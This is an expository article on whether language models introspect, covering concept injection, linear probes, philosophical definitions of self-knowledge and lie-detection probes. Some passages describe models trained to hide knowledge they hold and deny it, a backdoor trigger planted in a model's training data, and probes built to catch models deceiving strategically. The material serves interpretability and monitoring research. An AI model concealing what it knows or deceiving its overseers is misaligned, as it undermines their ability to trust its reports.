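# When a language model's internal state shapes its text, does the model know about that state?

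## Internal states, outputs and the question

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes many thousands of numbers that the reader never sees. A pattern in those numbers while the model processes text is an internal state. Internal states shape what a model writes. Since late 2025, several research groups have run experiments on the separate question of whether a model can also detect that it is in a particular internal state and report on that basis.

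In one trial from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told a Claude model, made by Anthropic, that someone might insert "thoughts" into its processing. Lindsey then added a pattern representing the word "ocean" to the model's internal numbers and asked whether it detected anything. The model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern shaped the reply, even though the model denied detecting it. Lindsey counts this as a failure of introspection, but adds that the model may have had some recognition of the injection, which an impulse to refuse such questions may have masked.

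### How a transformer gets from text to text

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets back a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

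$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, and the other two terms are what attention and the feed-forward network contribute there.

The running total is called the residual stream, a name from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes back to it. One eight-billion-parameter model discussed below has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position. These numbers, and the others that the network computes, are its activations. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

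After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

The additive design helps explain the ocean reply. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A pattern for "ocean" that enters at a middle layer can therefore reach the unembedding and raise the scores of words about the sea, even if no other part of the model detects the change. This is probably what happened, though Lindsey did not trace the route. Attention heads also read the residual streams at earlier positions, so the computation behind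 a later word can draw on earlier internal states as well as on the earlier words. A model could therefore learn to report on its states, though the design does not guarantee that it will.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model samples this text as it does any other output, then takes it back in as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But a model can also write a plausible reason for an answer that had another cause.

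### Reading a state and changing one

The commonest tool for reading activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts with known labels, say French and English, runs them through the model, saves the residual stream vector $x$ at some layer, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{French}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to the labelled examples. If the probe then does well on texts outside its training set, a simple reader can recover the label from that layer. The model itself takes no part in this and its behaviour does not change. Probes began as a diagnostic of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into active safety monitors. A relative of the probe, the logit lens, needs no training: it applies the unembedding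 matrix to a middle layer and lists the tokens which that layer already favours.

Concept injection instead writes to the residual stream. To make a concept vector, Lindsey prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by the chosen word, records the activations just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average of activations recorded the same way for many other words. The result is a vector $v$ that roughly represents the chosen concept. In a new conversation, the experimenter then replaces $x^{l}$ with $x^{l} + \alpha v$ at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model tends not to report weak injections, and very strong ones produce garbled text. The method is useful because the experimenter knows which concept was added to the model's state and can check the model's report against it.

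### Three claims inside "the model knows"

People say that a model "knows" something on quite different grounds, and much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that a state carries information that *p*. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells this out with mutual information,

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ the uncertainty that is left once $Y$ is known. Any positive value will do, which makes the claim cheap. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. It carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody navigates by the ink. A successful probe establishes information in this sense and no more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about decoding in general: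 it leaves open whether the model uses the property that the probe decodes.

A second claim is that the state influences the text. Probes cannot settle this, so researchers change the state and check whether the output changes to match. The two kinds of test can disagree, which should worry anyone who relies on probes alone. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose makers had planted a Latin phrase in its training data that switches its output from English to French. Probes trained on natural sentences classed the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the activations at the final position, at any of those layers, stopped the switch. The switch therefore depended on a signal that these probes missed, though a probe trained on triggered text might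 well have found it. The intervention is also blunt, since it harms the model's other abilities.

The third claim, that the model represents that it is in the state, differs in kind because it requires a meta-representation, meaning a state that is *about* another state of the same system. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that correlation is not enough. When a language model judges whether a film review is positive, it gets the answer from its own hidden states, and no one considers that introspection about sentiment. They compare this to programming. Every program uses the values in its memory, but only a "reflective" program can obtain a description of those values and act on that description.

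Lindsey's thought experiment separates the second claim from the third. He imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever drives it to say "love". The model writes "I am thinking about" and then, where a noun must follow, "love". The sentence is true, and the state caused it, but nothing in the model need have registered the state before the word came out. It is not unusual for a system to satisfy the second claim and fail the third. Yetman notes that a representation need not be open to introspection by the system that uses it, and that the standard examples in cognitive science, such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, work below the level of introspection.

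*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the ocean case first-order leakage, because the altered state directly affects the output. It contrasts this with second-order access, where the model's report represents the change instead of merely resulting from it. A model can also contain information that does not appear in its reports. In two open models of about seven billion parameters, Ferrara's linear probes detected an intervention on the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The models' answers about whether anything had changed were no better than guesses.

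The claims can differ widely when the internal state is a piece of knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model for a guessing game in which it gives hints about a city but must never name it. When a player asks outright for the capital of France, the model writes "I'm not sure". A logit lens applied to a middle layer ranks "Paris" near the top of its list of tokens. When a researcher replaces the model's internal pattern for Paris with the one for Rome, the hints change from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum. This is good evidence that the model knows the answer is Paris, in the sense of the first two claims.

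The claim that the model "knows that it is hiding Paris" is about the relation between an answer the model has computed and the text it is writing. Supporting it would require finding a state that appears whenever the model withholds an answer, whatever the answer is, and is absent when the model says "Paris" openly or has no answer to give. What the model says about withholding would also have to depend on that state. None of the evidence about Paris and Rome is relevant to this claim. Training could have produced "I'm not sure" just by lowering the score of one token in one kind of conversation.

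In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer questions in ways that suit a user of one gender, while denying that they know the user's gender. During the denial, tools such as the logit lens picked up strong signals for "female", in examples that the paper calls cherry-picked. The researchers conclude that the models have internalised their secrets and "are aware of" them, because the trained models did about as well on tasks needing the secret as a model without this training that had the secret in its prompt. This is a sound test of whether a model has the fact and uses it. It does not test whether anything in the model represents the concealment, which the researchers did not need to establish to extract the secret.

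*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a misuse monitor in production that is built on a probe. Such a monitor can work even if only the first claim is true. Some people read reasoning traces to learn why a model acted, and others question a model about itself, as Anthropic did in automated interviews with Claude Mythos Preview. Both groups need the text to report the internal state, which it may not do even when the state influences it.

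### Scoring a yes-or-no report

If a model says yes every time someone asks whether its state has changed, it will be right on every trial where the state has changed. Experiments therefore include sham trials, with the same questions and no intervention. The hit rate $H$ is the share of real trials on which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sham trials on which it says yes. Two standard measures, both of which Ferrara uses, combine them. The first is d-prime:

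$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with the given share of the area to its left. The second is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting half. The score can be graded, such as a stated confidence. When it is only yes or no, the formula reduces to

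$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

Chance is 0 for d-prime and 0.5 for AUROC.

A model might say yes on 20 of 100 injected trials and on none of 100 clean ones. These figures resemble Lindsey's for Claude Opus 4.1, although Lindsey counted a success only if the model also named the concept. The normal quantile of 0 is minus infinity, so the usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with $1/(2N)$, here 0.005, and a rate of 1 with $1 - 1/(2N)$. Then $d' = -0.84 - (-2.58) = 1.73$, up to rounding, and AUROC is 0.60. A model that always says yes has equal rates on injected and clean trials, so its $d'$ is 0 and its AUROC is 0.50, even though it is right on every injected trial.

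| Yes on injected trials | Yes on clean trials | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 2.45 | 0.60 |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

The middle rows show why neither AUROC nor d-prime is enough alone. A cautious model that misses most injections and a guesser that is slightly better than chance have the same AUROC but very different d-primes. But when the false-alarm rate is zero, d-prime depends heavily on the number of sham trials. Increasing that number from 100 to 1,000 raises d-prime from 1.73 to 2.45 with no change in the model's hit rate.

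Under this scoring, the ocean trial is a miss, the same as a trial on which the injection had no visible effect. High scores are ambiguous too. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. This rule could detect interventions reliably and score very well on both measures without monitoring the state as a state.

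## What counts as access to one's own state

When the threshold rule correctly prints "my activations were altered", the alteration caused the report. Some researchers would call this introspection and others would not. Further measurement of the rule's hit rate would not settle the disagreement, because they mean different things by "introspection". Philosophers had much the same disagreement about people long before language models existed.

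### How people know their own minds

One family of theories holds that people know their mental states by having further states about them. David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), and William Lycan, in *Consciousness and Experience* (1996), liken this to perception, with an inner sense that scans a person's first-order states roughly as the eyes scan a room. David Rosenthal, in *Consciousness and Mind* (2005), holds that the further states are thoughts. Someone who is aware of wanting coffee has a higher-order thought about the wanting, something like "I want coffee". Both versions require a meta-representation, and both allow a first-order state to occur without one. Rosenthal (2008) later asked what people gain from having conscious thoughts and desires, since these can also occur unconsciously, and found the answer far from clear. A similar doubt applies to language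 models. If a state can shape a model's text without a second state about it, it is unclear why training that rewards only the text would produce the second state.

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people find out what they think by interpretation, using the same kind of inference they apply to others. A woman who notices she has checked her phone nine times in an hour concludes that she is worried, and a friend watching her could conclude the same. This would help explain Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's finding (1977) that people often give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour.

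Transparency theories, which go back to Gareth Evans and which Alex Byrne defends in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), start from the odd fact that people can correctly answer questions about their beliefs without inspecting those beliefs. If someone asks a person whether she believes that a shop is open, she considers the day of the week and the shop's usual hours. Once she has decided that the shop is open, she says that she believes it is. Similarly, if a user asks a language model how it would answer some question, the model can compute the answer and describe it. Singh and colleagues point out that such self-simulation gives the model information that an outsider could not get from the prompt, although nothing second-order takes place.

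Singh and colleagues criticize only the claim that models have something like an inner sense or higher-order thoughts. They consider the interpretive view easier to satisfy. Anyone who accepts Carruthers's account of people cannot dismiss a model's self-report merely because the model inferred it from its own text. Whether the model inferred the report this way still matters in practice, because anyone else who has the text can draw the same inference.

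People seem to have no way of accessing much of what goes on in their own minds. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used the word "subdoxastic" (below belief) for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, viewers believed that this part looked nearer or farther than the rest. Presumably some state in their visual systems had registered the mismatch between the two images and produced the belief, but the viewers could not report that state.

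Stich uses two features to tell beliefs from subdoxastic states. A normal adult can report a belief when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help a person infer almost any other. The registered mismatch contributes to a judgement of depth but is otherwise cut off from the viewer's beliefs. A state can have one feature without the other. A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

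Another of Stich's cases comes from the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive without noticing the pupils, though some might have noticed if Hess had asked. Stich suggests that such a question would lead the men to form a new belief rather than reveal one they already had. In experiments on self-report, asking a model whether it detects an injected concept may likewise lead it to compute something about its state that it would not otherwise have computed.

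Block (1995) calls a state access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning (which he calls "inferentially promiscuous", following Stich) and for the rational control of action and of speech. He gives speech the least weight so that animals without language can have access-conscious states. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes "poised" to mean disposed in a certain way, so a state can be access-conscious even when it isn't being used.

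Block deliberately chose a notion of access that excludes the correct guesses people make in blindsight. People with this condition, which follows damage to the visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they can guess correctly. Block speculates that a specialised part of the brain holds the information and influences the response directly, without passing the information to the system in charge of reasoning and planning. The models in which Ferrara could decode an intervention with a probe are a more extreme case, because even their forced answers were no better than chance.

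Access in Block's sense is still first-order. Stich notes that toddlers will agree to something they believe but often cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" They can say what they believe without being able to report that they believe it. A language model may be in the same position with most of what it knows. Second-order access requires the report to depend on a representation of the state itself.

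### Definitions for language models

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a deliberately "lightweight" definition, the weakest considered here. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times. They don't count this as introspection, because Gemini was most likely imitating human accounts of writing. They do count a case where Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws each token, was low. Gemini had no direct access to this setting and cited the consistency of its own recent responses.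 The temperature had shaped those responses, and Comșa and Shanahan accept a causal link that passes through the model's output.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects to this definition and to a related one by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who require a system to represent its current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She argues that a language model has no persistent subject for the states to belong to. She also argues that genuine introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being reported. A person who feels pain cannot be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who it is. Gemini could make that mistake about temperature, because the evidence it used would support the same verdict about text from another model. Finally, she argues that if monitoring and adjusting oneself is enough, many systems that plainly do not introspect will qualify.

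The argument about a persistent subject bears on whether a model is a self, so we can set it aside when we ask whether one state represents another within a single computation. The argument about misidentification is harder to set aside, and Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. If he then says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and was caused by the internal state it describes. But he relied on a thermometer that anyone else in the room could have read.

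Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. If $r$ stands for reliability and $c$ for computational cost, a process $M$ in the model counts only if

$$r(M) > r(P) \quad \text{for every outside process } P \text{ with } c(P) \le c(M)$$

The process need not be very reliable, as long as outsiders do worse. The test counts the amount of computation, so slower hardware makes no difference. As it stands, a model would pass if it had a shortcut for learning the value of one of its own neurons. Song and colleagues suggest an amendment to exclude such low-level states.

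Singh and colleagues raise a problem that no such amendment would fix. Models trained to explain their own activations often do so better than other models can. But a model already computes in its own internal format, while another model has to learn to translate that format. Some advantage over other models therefore comes with the architecture, and it does not show that the model represents its own states as states.

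Ferrara defines second-order access as one part of the model's computation reading, summarising or otherwise using the state of another, so that the report represents the change. Under this definition, a learned association can be enough. But every layer of a transformer uses states that earlier layers produced, so the first half of the definition excludes almost nothing. Whether a model has second-order access therefore depends almost entirely on whether its report represents the change.

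Lindsey gives four criteria that expand on what that word might involve. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but ungrounded. The state must influence the description internally, which excludes a model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has "jailbroken" it (tricked it out of its usual restraints), as well as Gemini's judgement about temperature. Lastly, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation of the state, which the model has registered before or during the report.

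The model in Lindsey's "love" example fails this last criterion. To pass, it would need something like a representation of "a thought about love", which Lindsey compares to Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts. He acknowledges that his experiments do not demonstrate such representations directly. Instead, he tests for them indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. An impulse to say "love" would not by itself lead the model to answer "yes", so Lindsey reasons that a model that says yes after an injection and no otherwise must have registered the impulse in some way, perhaps only as something unusual in the context.

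Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The second, second-order computation, requires meta-representations of first-order states to produce the report. The second condition is close to Lindsey's last criterion, and the dispute is mostly about evidence, since Singh and colleagues hold that accurate answers alone cannot show that a model meets it.

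Authors also use "privileged access" in different ways. Singh and colleagues compare the model with someone who sees the input, whereas Song and colleagues include outsiders who can prompt the model and study what it writes. The term is most useful when it combines both comparisons and means access to information about a state that an outsider could not get as reliably from the input or the output with the same effort.

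### Three cases

Three simple systems show where the definitions differ, assuming that each system's report is correct. The first two are the threshold rule and the "love" impulse. The third is a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and then answers the question "Is your internal representation of this review positive?" This question turns Singh and colleagues' example of sentiment analysis into a request for a self-report, but the model could answer it with the same computation it would use to classify the review.

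| Definition | Sentiment classifier | Threshold rule | "Love" impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report with a causal link | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage over equally cheap outside processes | Fails | Depends on what outsiders can read | Fails if outsiders can sample the model |
| One part of the computation reads another | Unclear | Passes on the minimal reading | Fails |
| Accuracy, grounding, internality, metacognitive representation | Fails the last | Unclear on the last | Fails the last |
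| Privileged access and second-order computation | Fails both | Has the first, second not shown | Has the first, second not shown |

The causal-link definition is too weak to separate second-order access from leakage, because both satisfy it. Comșa and Shanahan were instead looking for some sense in which the word "introspection" could apply to present models at all.

Song and colleagues' test excludes the sentiment classifier because anyone can read the review. Whether the threshold rule passes depends on what the outsider can see. Someone who sees only the text may be unable to detect the alteration, but someone who can read the activations can measure a vector's size with as little computation as the rule needs. To check for the "love" impulse, an outsider could ask the same model, under the same stimulus, to write on any topic, and it would probably write a lot about love.

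The "love" impulse is clearly leakage under Ferrara's definition. The definition is harder to apply to the sentiment classifier, because later layers use what earlier layers computed but don't necessarily represent it as a state. The threshold rule satisfies the minimal reading of the definition, since one component measures a property of another component's state and the report depends on the result.

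Lindsey's criteria don't settle whether the threshold rule counts as access to the model's own state. An internal signal for "this vector is large" exists before the report, and Lindsey allows the model's recognition to capture a single property of the state, so the rule might qualify. But if the signal only raises the probability of one sentence, the report looks like a direct translation of the state into words, which would count against it.

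### When a detector becomes a representation

The threshold rule raises an old question about representation, which Singh and colleagues approach through the philosopher William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Ramsey considers a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes because its two bonded metals expand at different rates. In a thermostat, the bending strip closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip tracks temperature reliably, and its bending causes the right response. But calling it a representation of temperature adds nothing to what the physics of the strip already explains. It would add something if the system used the strip as a stand-in for temperature, for instance by comparing today's bend with yesterday's to decide when to order fuel.

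The threshold rule is like the strip. It responds to the model's own processing and produces a true sentence about it, but it seems possible to describe the whole causal chain without saying that the model represents its state.

One objection is that a condition of this sort may be untestable, because any report could come from a sufficiently elaborate chain of detectors, which a sceptic could always describe in first-order terms. Singh and colleagues concede part of this. They offer no criterion for testing second-order computation directly, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also say that a model could pass their more demanding version of Lindsey's experiment without showing that it uses meta-representations.

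They reply that some evidence would count in favour, even though later findings could overturn it. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just the one in the experiment. Other parts of the model should use the feature as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer or lower a stated confidence. Researchers should also be able to separate what the feature supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. To test whether it represents an intervention, they can produce a large vector without intervening, and then intervene without producing a large vector. A feature that represents interventions should respond only in the second case, while one that detects vector size will respond only in the first.

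This answers the objection that the condition can't be tested, but researchers could still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Generalisation is the least decisive sign. Singh and colleagues accept that a representation of one specific property may rightly be narrow, so a failure to generalise is hard to interpret unless the researchers said beforehand what the feature was supposed to represent. The threshold rule, as they describe it, has none of the signs. The system uses the rule's signal only to print a sentence, and anything that produces a large vector will trigger it.

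Singh and colleagues also place the burden of proof on those who claim introspection. They see no reason to give a circuit that produces self-reports a special name if it doesn't differ in any important way from circuits for ordinary tasks. That is a reasonable policy for interpreting experiments, though finding no important difference would not prove that the circuit represents nothing about the model. They add that researchers who study language models have an advantage over those who study people, because they can observe every step of the computation.

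### Other routes to a correct report

Second-order access is one causal route from a state to a report about it:

$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{representation of the state} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

Several other routes can end in the same words. The shortest is direct leakage, as in the "love" impulse:

$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

Lindsey's yes-or-no question makes leakage less likely, because the state pushes towards "love" and the question calls for "yes". It may not exclude leakage altogether. A concept vector comes from moments when the model is about to discuss the concept, so it may carry an inclination to bring the subject up. If the model plans even a few words ahead, "Yes, I notice a thought about the ocean" is a natural way to get to the ocean, and "no" closes the subject. The route would then have an extra step in it and still no recognition of the state:

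$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{inclination to mention the ocean} \rightarrow \text{"yes"} \rightarrow \text{"ocean"}$$

A model can also read its own output. Once it has written three sentences about the sea, it can infer from them that something is inclining it towards the sea:

$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{earlier output} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

Comșa and Shanahan count this route as introspection. Lindsey and Song et al. treat it as an alternative to introspection, because another reader of the same sentences could reach the same conclusion.

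With inference from the input, the state and the report have a common cause, and the state may play no part in producing the report:

$$\text{state} \leftarrow \text{input} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

If a user writes an angry message, the model will probably form some internal representation of anger. If the user then asks what the model is representing, "anger" is a good answer, but anyone who had read the message could have given it, so it doesn't show that the model has access to its own state. The same problem can arise even when researchers derive the correct answers from the model's activations. Singh and colleagues found experiments of this kind in which simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

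Training can create a common cause of another kind. Suppose that a developer trains a model to take risks, and the model later describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have done two separate things, giving the model the tendency and also storing a description of it:

$$\text{tendency} \leftarrow \text{training} \rightarrow \text{stored self-description} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

This is an example of causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces a correct report by a route that does not pass through the reported state. A man whose wife has told him that he snores can truthfully report it, though he has never observed it. An experimenter could mistake the model's report for a grounded one, because training the model towards caution would change both the tendency and the description, as it would if the report were grounded. To tell the difference, the experimenter would have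 to change the tendency while leaving the stored description alone, or the other way round. Singh and colleagues note that causal bypassing has not been ruled out in an experiment where models were trained to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences and then asked to report those preferences.

Stored descriptions are less of a concern in concept injection, because a vector for "ocean" contains no obvious information about injections and the model cannot have learned in training which trials would include one. Other kinds of bypassing are still possible, such as through an inclination to talk about the ocean, because nobody knows everything an injected vector changes.

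Ferrara describes a route that is easy to overlook. The experimenter's question is itself text that the model has to process. If the intervention is still active while the model reads "Has anything about your computation changed?", it may alter how the model encodes the question. The model then answers a slightly different question:

$$\text{intervention} \rightarrow \text{altered reading of the question} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

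Ferrara calls this probe-encoding perturbation. "Probe" here means the question put to the model, not a classifier trained on its activations. An experimenter can remove the perturbation by switching the intervention off before the question begins. Any remaining signal must then have persisted from the earlier processing.

General anomaly detection is the last route, and the hardest to classify:

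$$\text{injection or strange prompt} \rightarrow \text{unusual state} \rightarrow \text{signal that something is unusual} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

If an experiment has only trials with an injection and trials without one, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detects only that its state is unusual will score as well as one that detects the alteration. Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell the two apart by adding prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without an injection. Models often reported injections in these cases too.

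### The case for counting anomaly detection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, deny that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. Using Lindsey's criteria, they count a model as having introspective access if it detects a change that someone has made inside it and its report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into an answer. The model need not know what caused the change.

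This is plausible. A passenger on a ship can report that she feels ill without knowing whether the waves or her lunch caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could likewise represent the content of a model's states without representing where those states came from. Their finding that models confuse prompts with injections is therefore evidence against the specific claim that the reports track interventions on the activations, but it does not show that the models lack second-order access to unusual states.

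It is still disputed what the anomaly signal represents. An out-of-place word also puts a language model into an unusual state, and detecting such words helps with ordinary text prediction because writers often go on to correct or explain them. A detector that developed for this purpose may represent something like "this text is odd". If an injected vector triggers that detector, the model may write that it notices something strange in its processing. That report would be true, but it would be based on a false signal that the text is odd.

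In their own task, Zou and colleagues keep the text identical and have the model say at which of ten marked positions they altered its internal state, or that they altered none. A signal that only registered that something was odd would not be enough to identify the position. But a model could in principle send information from each position to the matching label without representing anything about its own processing, so they also study the components that produce the answer.

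The most informative evidence would be how the rest of the model uses the signal when nobody asks about injections. If the signal leads the model to recheck its work or lower its confidence in its answer, even when the text is ordinary, it serves as information about the model's processing. If it leads only to remarks about the text, the simpler description is that the model has an oddity detector that experimenters can trigger by changing the model's internal state.

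## Lie-detection probes

A model that detects odd text and a model that monitors its own processing can produce the same results in an experiment that isn't designed to distinguish them. Lie-detection research has a similar problem. A probe that separates a model's lies from its honest answers may be detecting what the model represents as true, but it may also be detecting the instruction to lie, the style of the answer, or the answer itself.

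### How to build a lie probe

A supervised lie probe is usually a linear probe trained on texts with labels such as "honest" and "lie". The texts may be single statements or whole transcripts, and the researcher saves the activations at one layer and one position, usually near the end of the text. The position matters because the activations at each token in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round", where only the activations at "round" can draw on the whole sentence.

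She then fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. If $x_i$ is the vector for text $i$, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for a lie and $-1$ for an honest text, she minimises

$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right)$$

over $N$ training texts. The loss shrinks as lies get large positive scores and honest texts get large negative ones. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use this loss for their linear probes, after rescaling the activations. A new text gets the score

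$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and the researcher either flags every text above some threshold or computes an AUROC from the scores of the lies and the honest texts.

The arithmetic behind a lie-detection probe is easy, and nearly all the difficulty comes from labeling the examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) starts from the philosopher Don Fallis's account that lying means stating something one believes to be false. A proper label therefore requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers have usually based their labels on something easier to record, such as whether the statement is true or which instruction they gave the model.

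### From false statements to deceptive instructions

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. They wrote about 6,000 true and false sentences, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six topics and ran them through Facebook's OPT 6.7b. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed merely by learning facts about cities. It did fairly well. Despite the paper's title, the model in this experiment only processed sentences that people had written and told no lies of its own.

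Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe on the larger LLaMA 30b and got accuracies of 0.81 to 0.83 on scientific facts, depending on the layer. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.41, which is worse than guessing and roughly what one would expect from a probe that often ignores the "not". Training new probes on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts only to between 0.53 and 0.60. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. Later researchers put negated statements in the training data, which addresses this fault but doesn't prevent a probe from learning other features that happen to correlate with truth.

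Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probes are trained. The researcher places the same factual statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. The model writes neither copy of the statement. The probe learns to predict which instruction came before it. The researcher discards the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. These probes transferred well to some scenarios very different from the training data, including one about concealed insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 and above.

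Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a "self-description" probe, which needs almost no data. They asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". According to von Klinski and colleagues, this probe worked best in the opposite orientation to the one you would expect, and it did badly on their tests, described below. It would have been the strongest candidate in this literature for a probe that reads the model's representation of its own deceit.

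### Memorisation

A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters by training each probe twice. In one run it learned to label words with their parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the other it learned a control task in which every distinct word had a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. The only way to learn the control task is to memorise words. They defined

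$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally good if judged only on the real task. Azaria and Mitchell's probe is also a neural network, the less selective type, though testing it on an unseen topic offers some protection against memorisation.

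A probe's control has to account for the particular shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation vector from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among vectors from the same position. The real probes still beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

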